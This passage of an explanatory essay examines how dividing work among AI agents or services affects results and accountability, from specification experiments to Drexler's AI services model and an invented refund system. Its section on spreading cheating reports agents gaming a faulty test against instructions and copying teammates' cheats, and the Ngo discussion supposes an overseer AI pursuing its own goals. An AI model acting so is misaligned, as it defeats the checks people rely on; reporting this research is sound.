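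In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested coordinators with more power. One agent analyzed the task and assigned a role to each of the others, who then worked at the same time. In the other arrangement, agents worked one after another in a fixed order. Each saw what the earlier agents had finished and chose its own role or decided to contribute nothing. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential team scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the coordinator's team at 0.767. The gap was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

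The advantage may come from seeing finished work, since the coordinator's team had to rely on a plan made before anyone started. Another AI model scored the answers by reading them. No program had to run, so two contributions could conflict in a way that only a test would have exposed.

### Specifications in place of conversation

Teams that can't talk may still succeed if the specification gives enough detail. *The Specification Gap* tests how well this works on 51 programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. Each task was to write a class, a group of functions that share stored data. For example, a class for the shop's basket might have functions to add an item, remove an item and calculate the total.

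In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a program combined the halves. The researcher deliberately gave the two agents conflicting instructions, telling one always to store data as a list and the other always to use a dictionary, which finds each entry by a key such as a product number. If one agent's function stores the basket as a list and the other's is written for a dictionary, the basket won't work, even though each half may be sensible.

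The researcher then removed more and more detail from the specification. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 89% | 58% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 78% | 43% |
| Simplified descriptions that did not name the data structures | 66% | 37% |
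| Only the functions' names and inputs | 56% | 25% |

A better specification helped a lot. Two agents with a full specification did slightly better than one agent with the barest specification. When the description said to add a job to a particular list, both agents generally used a list, regardless of their own preferences.

But the gap between one agent and two stayed at about 30 percentage points throughout, so even the fullest specification did not replace a shared decision. Part of the gap arose because only the single agent could see the code that sets up the stored data. When the researcher also showed this code to both members of the pair in a further experiment, they still scored about 16 points below the single agent.

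The study attributes those 16 points to the difficulty of writing compatible code independently, but the agents' conflicting instructions may also have contributed. The two agents were given opposing preferences in every condition, and the researcher used a setting that made their output more varied than the single agent's. Without those instructions, they might have chosen the same data structure with no discussion, since they were copies of one model. The experiment shows that teams with different habits can write incompatible code, but it probably exaggerates how often identical agents would do so.

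A third agent could repair the damage. In an experiment that cost $3.54, the researcher had pairs of agents write their halves from the least detailed specification, then asked a third agent to merge them.

| What the merging agent received besides the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| The barest specification | 53% |
| The barest specification and a list of conflicts | 53% |
| The full specification | 89% |
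| The full specification and a list of conflicts | 82% |

The list of conflicts showed where the halves disagreed, such as where one used a list and the other a dictionary. Knowing about a disagreement didn't help an agent that couldn't tell which half was right. Similarly, the orbiter's navigators could see a discrepancy for months without knowing its cause.

With the full specification, the merging agent matched the 88% scored by a single agent that wrote everything from the same specification. It may therefore have rewritten the class and made little use of the two halves. The experiment shows that an agent with full information and the power to change everything can rescue a badly divided project, but it doesn't show whether dividing the project saved any work.

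Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, found that merging independent designs could produce a worse result than having a single agent write one. They compared 12 arrangements of agents, mostly copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, on eight software design tasks. Three AI models scored the 520 resulting designs out of 5. A single agent averaged 4.51 in one attempt, while merging three independent designs gave averages between 3.66 and 4.33, depending on the method. The merging agent received about 25,000 tokens of designs and wrote only around 5,000, so the merged designs may have lost marks for being cut short as well as for being inconsistent.

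Reviewers were more useful. The average rose to 4.61 when one agent kept control of the whole design and a different model criticized it.

### Divisions of work that change the code

None of these experiments tested whether a team's structure affects the structure of working code. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) comes closer. It compares six arrangements of agents on 164 short programming problems, using two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to produce 1,968 solutions. The simplest arrangement is one agent that writes code. Others add an analyst to plan the solution, a tester to criticize it, or a debugger to run it and have the coder repair it.

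Putting an analyst before the coder made the code longer and more complicated. With GPT-4o, the median solution grew from five lines to eight. One problem was to find the largest number in a list. With GPT-4o-mini, three arrangements produced a two-line answer that used Python's built-in function, while the other three produced ten lines with their own loop and several input checks. All six answers were correct. Across all the problems, the arrangements that produced longer code were no more accurate.

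Adding a debugger to the analyst and coder brought the median back to five lines. This is puzzling, because the debugger ran only when code failed a visible test, and most solutions were correct. The reversal may come from some detail of how Ashrafi connected the agents, so it is weak evidence that debugging simplifies code.

The effect of the analyst is better evidence that organization can shape a design, because only the division of work changed while the model and the problems stayed the same. However, the teams of two wrote longer versions of the same small function, rather than the two-part programs that Conway's compiler story would suggest. Problems this small leave little room for a program to mirror the team's structure, so no experiment has yet properly tested the strong version of Conway's law.

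### Cheating that spreads

A team can also behave in ways that tests of its individual members would not reveal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

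Among agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The rate of cheating among agents working alone was therefore a poor predictor of how they behaved in a team.

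In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents may have taken the record as a sign that cheating was allowed, or they may simply have learned a method that worked. Both probably mattered, because agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted.

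One sentence in the instructions could also cause cheating. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included this sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for agents in teams, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence described how one part of the system worked, and whoever wrote it might not have expected it to change how agents treated a rule elsewhere in the instructions.

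Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

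The outcome also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat by a teammate. These experiments show that a team can behave much worse than its members do alone, but not that every team will.

### Older and newer models

AI models improve quickly, so results from one may not apply to its successors.

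| Study | Models that did the work |
|---|---|
| Destefanis and Aste | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| *The Specification Gap* | Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Kanamarlapudi and K | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-OSS 120B as a reviewer in some arrangements |
| Ashrafi | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| Dochkina | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v3.2 |
| Vaid | Several models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 |

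Destefanis and Aste used the same model for their repeat, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the invoice task with a newer one. A more capable agent might ask its neighbor exactly where to round and resolve the question in two messages.

Existing comparisons between models give mixed results. In *The Specification Gap*, the average difference between one agent and two was 31.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 32.3 points with the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the choice between those models hardly affected it. Dochkina found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did slightly better when they chose their own roles than when their roles were fixed, while GLM-5 agents did worse. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A ranking of models by how well they behave in teams may therefore change with the setting.

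### Machine-checked mathematics

The most impressive results from large teams of agents are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but it was written for human readers. Dozens of agents translated a simplified version of it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. They took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

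A larger project followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

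So many parts can fit together because Lean does not allow unwritten conventions. An agent can use another agent's theorem only through its statement, which must list every condition. If the theorem is stated for positive numbers and an agent applies it to zero, Lean rejects the step. In the invoice task, the equivalent would be a checker that would not connect steps 7 and 8 until both agents had stated whether the tax was rounded. The agents would not need to understand or even discuss each other's work.

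In Anthropic's early attempts, the agents had some success, but even with strict checking they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorem statements and how they depend on one another. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, explains that the map lets people and agents work on different parts in parallel. It also let every agent see the whole plan without anyone having to read the whole proof.

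*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model later reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof in 30 hours in pre-release testing. The agents therefore did not need the specialized platform, although they still had a shared record.

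A Chinese project on the classification of finite simple groups shows where teams of this kind still need central control. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, describes FormaTheoria, a system that runs independent tasks at the same time but makes any change that could affect the whole proof one at a time, to keep everything consistent. This was still 4.2 times as fast as doing all the work in sequence. When something is doubtful, the system stops and passes the question to a person.

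Nobody had the same agents build the same proof without a checker, so these projects were not controlled experiments. But they fit a pattern that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports from its own tests. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

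The parts of human work on the same mathematics did not fit together as reliably. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument while building the Lean proof and had to take another route. FormaTheoria also had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. Mathematicians had lived with these defects for years, much as the shop's teams might live with an unwritten rule about sales tax.

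Most software can't yet have the same protection, because a checker needs an exact statement of what the whole system is supposed to do. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's standard library of mathematics. An online shop has thousands of requirements, many of which nobody has written down. If its programmers proved that the checkout follows its specification, but the specification didn't mention stock levels, the shop would still sell out-of-stock lamps.

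## Whether AI built as separate services would have an owner for its overall behavior

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem each had a small task and an exact statement of what counted as success. Advanced AI might take a similar form, with many systems that each do a limited job instead of one that does everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes this idea in detail as the AI services model. If companies build AI this way, Conway's law suggests that the boundaries between services will follow the boundaries between teams and suppliers. People might understand such a system better than they would understand a single large model, or each team might be responsible for its own service and nobody for the system's overall behavior.

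### Drexler's proposal

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler pointed out that people value AI for the work it does, and that companies mostly sell this work as services such as translation and image recognition. He was responding to a common picture in AI safety research, in which AI development leads to a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. A service in his sense performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Translating a document is bounded because the job ends when the text is finished, even if doing it well takes wide knowledge of history and engineering.

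One of the services would develop new services. If a shop needed an AI to handle refunds and none existed, the development service could build one, perhaps by combining existing parts. The collection could then in principle do any task, so Drexler calls it comprehensive AI services. He is partly describing how companies already build AI and partly giving advice. He does not claim that this approach is safe in itself, and he warns that people could use such services to do harm or to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid.

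In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares an AI system of this kind to a human institution running a large project. Some teams propose plans, others choose among them, and others carry them out or check the results. He writes that "No single person understands everything", yet spacecraft reach the Moon. In his view, trust should come from the arrangement of competing proposals, critics and monitors rather than from the reliability of every part.

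So Drexler does not expect dividing AI into services to let anyone understand the whole system, but he thinks a good arrangement can work without that understanding. His comparison is fair, but the same kind of institution also lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, because its arrangement had no one checking a file that passed between two teams.

### The case that division spreads understanding

One reason to expect better understanding is that engineers can test bounded tasks. Drexler argues that developers can test each component separately and reuse the reliable ones in new systems. For example, they could test a component that predicts what people will approve of without worrying that it belongs to an agent with a reason to deceive them. This is an advantage, but a test result applies only to the kind of input the developers tried, and a new system may send a reused component something different.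 Drexler therefore also wants tests of whole systems, which the services model makes possible but does not guarantee.

Engineers can also inspect what passes between services, even if the inner workings of learned components remain incomprehensible, as Drexler accepts they may. They can decide what information each component receives, and a component cannot pass on information it does not have. They can also watch which services each component calls. A system that organizes food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called one for making nerve poisons, an engineer would know something was wrong without understanding how either system worked.

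This argument depends on the exchanges being readable. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they would stay readable. He argued that systems whose parts and interfaces people have to specify, or even just understand, will lose out to systems that learn their own. Models trained as a single unit were already outperforming ones assembled from separately designed stages. Developers who train several services together might get better results by letting them exchange long lists of numbers that no one can interpret. The company's charts would still show separate services, but an engineer would learn little from inspecting what passed between them.

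In one of Drexler's own examples, a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. The experts specialized during training without anyone assigning them roles. Drexler takes this as evidence that dividing labor is efficient, but he also calls the specialties peculiar. Parts that a system learns for itself may not correspond to any job a manager could give to a team.

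Many current systems avoid unreadable messages because their components are language models that write to each other in ordinary language. But Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out a different problem with these systems in *Loosely-Structured Software*. Programmers of traditional software write down which part calls which, whereas an AI agent often reads descriptions of the available tools and other agents, chooses among them, and works out in words what each side will provide. Two teams cannot negotiate such an interface in advance because it doesn't exist until a request arrives.

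The agents may also rewrite the instruction files that guide them, so last week's records may not describe today's system. Zhang and colleagues propose remedies such as fixed mediators that route the agents' requests and written contracts between agents, but have tested only the basic mechanisms. An engineer can read every message in such a system and still not know which services the next refund will involve.

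Another reason to expect better understanding is that more people would know some part well. Drexler suggests that dividing complementary capabilities among organizations could make them depend on each other and give them a reason to be open with each other, although he adds that policymakers might have reasons to prefer centralization. If three teams of five people each build part of a refund system, 15 people know some of it in detail, compared with five if one team built it all, but perhaps none of them can predict what happens to a customer's claim.

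Even the teams' better understanding of the parts may not last. Drexler expects people to move from building components to describing tasks and evaluating performance as AI takes over more of the development work. A team could then be in charge of a service that none of its members had built or studied.

### Who combines the services

Someone or something must decide which services to use for a new task and how to combine them. Ngo argues that this job is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. An AI overseer trained to do it would have to plan over long periods and monitor the results, so it might not be bounded as the other services are. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete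 with a unified one.

Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. This trade-off also applies to understanding. If each service does very little, a person can understand any one of them, but most of the system's behavior then comes from how they are combined.

He also expects companies to remove people from the process to save time and money. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep one. The services could then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible for shareholders. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

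Drexler answers that people can keep the important decisions. He argues that speed matters most in tactical decisions and quality matters more in strategic ones, where an AI that could make an excellent decision could equally well present excellent options. Senior managers will probably want to keep their authority. This is plausible for the decision to open a factory but less reassuring for refunds, because no senior manager wants to review thousands of small claims, and each one is settled before anyone could discuss it.

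### Correct parts and entangled models

Drexler acknowledges that some combinations of stable, well-tested components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He also thinks that connected services might begin to act like an agent even though nobody designed them to. He expects developers to notice which designs cause trouble and avoid them, partly because small failures usually come before large ones. But somebody has to be looking for failures of the combination. The experiments in which AI agents copied their teammates' cheating show that testing agents one at a time can miss such failures.

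Learned components make such failures harder to prevent. A programmer can specify exactly what a tax calculation should return for any price, but nobody can do the same for a model that recognizes suspicious refund claims, so developers train it on examples. The examples contain conventions that the developers may not know about, so nobody has a complete list of what a neighboring team must leave unchanged.

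Sculley and colleagues at Google described a related problem in 2015 and called it entanglement. A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one can change how much the model relies on the others. They summarized this as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a fraud model uses the price of an item, the age of the customer's account and a description of the complaint. If another team makes the descriptions more detailed, then the next time the fraud model's developers retrain it, it may rely more on the descriptions and less on the price. Its decisions about expensive items can change even though nobody changed the prices and every input still has the right format.

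Entanglement weakens the comparison between AI services and ordinary software services. Drexler cites the same work by Sculley and colleagues for another finding, that the learned model is only a small part of a real machine-learning system and the surrounding software is vast. He uses this to support the view that developers already build AI from distinct parts. Both findings can be true, since parts that are clearly separate in the code can still depend on each other's usual behavior.

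### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

Technical boundaries can also affect what people feel responsible for. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the engineers worked in something like a supply chain of components and services. They accepted responsibility for the components they directly controlled, which could lead them to ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

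The attitude is often reasonable, because an engineer who writes a general tool for recognizing text cannot know everything that customers will do with it. But everyone else in the chain can reason the same way. Interviews on this scale can show how engineers think about their duties, but not how often harm results or whether engineers who build a whole product alone feel more responsible.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) studied the same problem among companies. They use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for arrangements in which several actors help produce, deploy and use an AI system, and they stress how little each supplier can see of the rest. A company may know its direct customers but not who uses their products, so it could miss a harmful combination even if it felt responsible for preventing one.

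This can leave an injured person with no one to go to for a remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Few suppliers keep records beyond their own stage, so it is hard to trace where a failure began or find the company that can repair it.

The same thing can happen inside one company. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions under which nobody answers for an AI system's results. In one, teams and levels of management share responsibility until nobody can say which of them is answerable. The list doesn't show how often accountability fails in these ways.

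### A refund system with four services

These problems can combine, as in this invented example. The online shop replaces its refund clerks with four AI services built by three teams. A reader service turns each customer's message into a short form. A fraud scorer flags suspicious claims. A decision service pays the claim, refuses it or requests a photograph of the damage, and a letter writer writes to the customer with the outcome.

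| Service | Team | What the team tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Customer service | Whether the form gives the same reason for the complaint as a clerk would |
| Fraud scorer | Fraud | Whether it flags past claims that turned out to be dishonest |
| Decision service | Payments | Whether it applies the refund policy correctly to every form |
| Letter writer | Customer service | Whether letters are polite and accurate and give the deadline |

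All four services pass their tests. But the reader writes "unclear" in the form's field for complaint details whenever it cannot work out what happened, whereas the clerks wrote it only if they had phoned the customer and still could not get a consistent story. "Unclear" was therefore a good sign of fraud in the old records, which the fraud team used to train its scorer.

The reader never phones anyone, and it is much more likely to mark a claim "unclear" when the customer is writing in a second language. The scorer flags every claim marked this way, and the decision service asks for a photograph and refuses the claim if none arrives within seven days. The letter writer makes this request in the shop's language, which some of these customers don't read well enough to understand what they have to do. The table shows what might happen to customers whose claims are all valid.

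| | Customers writing in their first language | Customers writing in a second language |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Claims marked "unclear" and flagged | 50 | 40 |
| Customers who send no photograph in time | 10 | 20 |
| Share of valid claims refused | 1% | 20% |

The shop's refusal rate for valid claims is 20 times as high for customers writing in a second language as for other customers. A manager who saw only the overall rate, 30 of 1,100 valid claims or 2.7%, might find it acceptable.

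The problem may also get worse if the fraud team retrains its scorer every month and counts refused claims as fraud, because the 30 honest customers would then be recorded as cheats. Two thirds of them were writing in a second language, although second-language writers made only 9% of the valid claims. The scorer may then begin to flag other things typical of second-language writers, such as the products they tend to buy, without anyone changing a rule.

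No team tests whether people with valid claims get their money. Each team accepts the other services' output without questioning it, much like the agents in the invoice experiment. Even running all four services together might not reveal the problem, because the teams might write every test message in fluent sentences.

Suppose the shop's director makes one person responsible for seeing that valid claims are paid, and gives her authority over all three teams. She has a clerk phone a sample of refused customers every week. Nobody has to guess the cause in advance for this check to work, and after a few weeks of calls she would notice how many of the wrongly refused customers had trouble with the language.

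She could require the reader to mark such messages "hard to read" instead of "unclear" and send them to a clerk. She could also have the letter writer reply in the customer's language and stop the fraud team from treating a missing photograph as proof of fraud. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each of the 90 claims that the reader could not interpret would need 15 hours. None of the three teams had a reason to pay for those hours, because each team's service was already passing its tests.

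An owner can still fail if she judges the system by its overall refusal rate of 2.7%, because she may look no further. Making her responsible gives her a reason to investigate and the power to act on what she finds, but she also needs the knowledge and information that the owner of a whole product needed in the earlier cases.

### A single large model as the comparison

The realistic alternative to the four services is one large model that reads a customer's message and decides whether to pay. Its developer would also divide the work, perhaps among people who choose the training data, train the model and test it. None of them could explain every decision it makes, so it would be unfair to compare the four services with a system that somebody fully understands. Drexler argues that putting a complex task inside one opaque system hides the task's internal structure but doesn't remove it.

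A single refund model trained on the clerks' old decisions could learn to treat claims from people who write in a second language as less trustworthy, just as the four services did. The fault might be harder to find, because an engineer would have no form on which to see the word "unclear" 40 times in 100 claims.

*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) provides some evidence that undivided systems also have internal conflicts. It examines system prompts, the long written instructions that companies give to AI coding agents. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code was a single document of 1,490 lines. One part told the agent to always use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes told it never to use that tool. Mason infers that these passages were written by different teams or at different times. An agent that meets such a contradiction follows one instruction or the other without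 giving an error message, so its users may never learn of the conflict.

Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, assembled its prompt from separate modules. The prompt's most serious faults were in how these modules interacted. For example, when a conversation grew too long, a module that summarized it could delete preferences the user had asked the agent to save.

The kind of fault varied with the prompt's structure, but the severity did not. However, Mason examined only three prompts, each with a different structure and from a different company, and the Claude Code prompt was about five and six times as long as the other two. So the results cannot show which structure is safer, but they do show that keeping everything in one document doesn't prevent its parts from conflicting.

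The designs probably do differ in what people think to test. The developers of a single refund model have little to measure except its decisions, so they will compare those with the right answers. With four services, each team can meet a sensible intermediate target without checking the final result. Separate services may therefore make it more likely that nobody looks for a fault, even if they make it easier to locate once somebody does. To find out, researchers would have to build each design both with and without an owner for its overall behavior.

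### Assigning an owner by law or contract

A company can assign responsibility regardless of how its software is divided. The shop owes its customers their refunds whichever service made the mistake, because they bought from the shop. A law can do the same for a supply chain by making one company responsible for the finished product.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. A company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes over these duties. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for many free and open-source components. Deciding a shop's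 refunds is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so these rules would probably not cover the example.

A business made responsible for an AI system it uses may still be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons for this. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realize that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the business starts using them together. The refund system's fault is of the third kind, so the shop could not have learned of it by asking each supplier for a complete account of its own product.

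The proposed remedy would keep the user mainly responsible but give suppliers a share of the responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This would put some of the duty on the companies best placed to act. It could also reward suppliers for staying ignorant, unless the law takes account of what they should have known.

Companies can also assign owners internally. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly from the consulting firm PwC, divides a company's AI system into four areas, each with an owner and a written contract.

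| Area | Main owner | How often it typically changes |
|---|---|---|
| Business capability, such as handling refunds | Head of the business product, with its developers | Hours to weeks |
| Software that approves and runs capabilities | AI platform and governance teams | Days to months |
| Computing equipment and security | Infrastructure and security teams | Weeks to years |
| Company data | Chief information officer, with data specialists | Weeks to years |

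Liu and colleagues note that a business unit usually already owns a result such as customer service. If so, at many companies the head of customer service would own the refund system's behavior, but might not know how the fraud scorer uses the word "unclear". Their design also has the second area approve a whole sequence of actions along with the data it uses, because capabilities that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

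The evidence for the design is still limited. A small reference program handled all 1,024 combinations of simulated faults as its specification required. But the researchers have not yet tested their central hypothesis, that a company can add computing capacity without changing what its AI does, and add capabilities without changing how the system responds to extra capacity. Somebody would also have to notice the clerks' unwritten convention before anyone could write it into a contract.

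### An AI that reads every part

An AI might have time to learn every part of a system even if no person does. Mason had language models from ten developers read the Claude Code prompt one after another, each with a list of the earlier models' findings, and used smaller groups for the other two prompts. The models reported 152 findings at a total cost of 27 cents, not counting one model that Mason used through a subscription. One finding was the loss of saved preferences in Gemini CLI. Google independently reported and patched the symptom, but Mason thinks the underlying flaw remained.

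The total of 152 overstates the number of faults. In October 2026, Mason published a correction acknowledging that nobody had recorded a human verdict on each finding. The models rated 41 of the findings as merely curious and only 14 as alarming. AI was not always necessary to find conflicts. In a separate analysis of the Claude Code prompt, Mason labeled 21 conflicts by hand and judged that an ordinary program could have caught 20.

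Still, being able to read so much so easily changes what is practical. The AI systems at Meta and Kuaishou have already helped engineers with software too large for one person to learn, although neither system had to predict what that software would do.

An AI that read all the shop's code and instructions would find the word "unclear" in both the reader and the scorer, and would probably conclude that the two uses matched. The code never recorded what the clerks had meant by the word. To discover the difference, the AI would have to question former clerks or compare old forms with telephone records. It could also send the system thousands of invented claims in different languages and styles and see which it refused. This testing would be tedious for a person, but it could reveal the harm even if nobody knew the cause.

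Giving one AI access to everything conflicts with part of Drexler's case for services, which is that engineers can limit what each component knows. An AI that reads every part and advises on how to combine them would resemble the overseer that worried Ngo. A company could reduce the danger by letting the AI read and report but not change anything. The AI should also be separate from the system it examines, since Mason argues that a model carrying out contradictory instructions smooths over the contradictions and so cannot be relied on to report them.

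People may also understand less as they rely on AI more. Wheeler's argument about AI-written code applies here. If the teams stop studying their services because an AI can explain them, they may lose the ability to tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

The owner of the refund system would have less trouble checking a report about results. If an AI warned her that the shop was refusing a fifth of valid claims from people writing in a second language, she could have a clerk phone some of them, without needing to understand how any of the four services worked.
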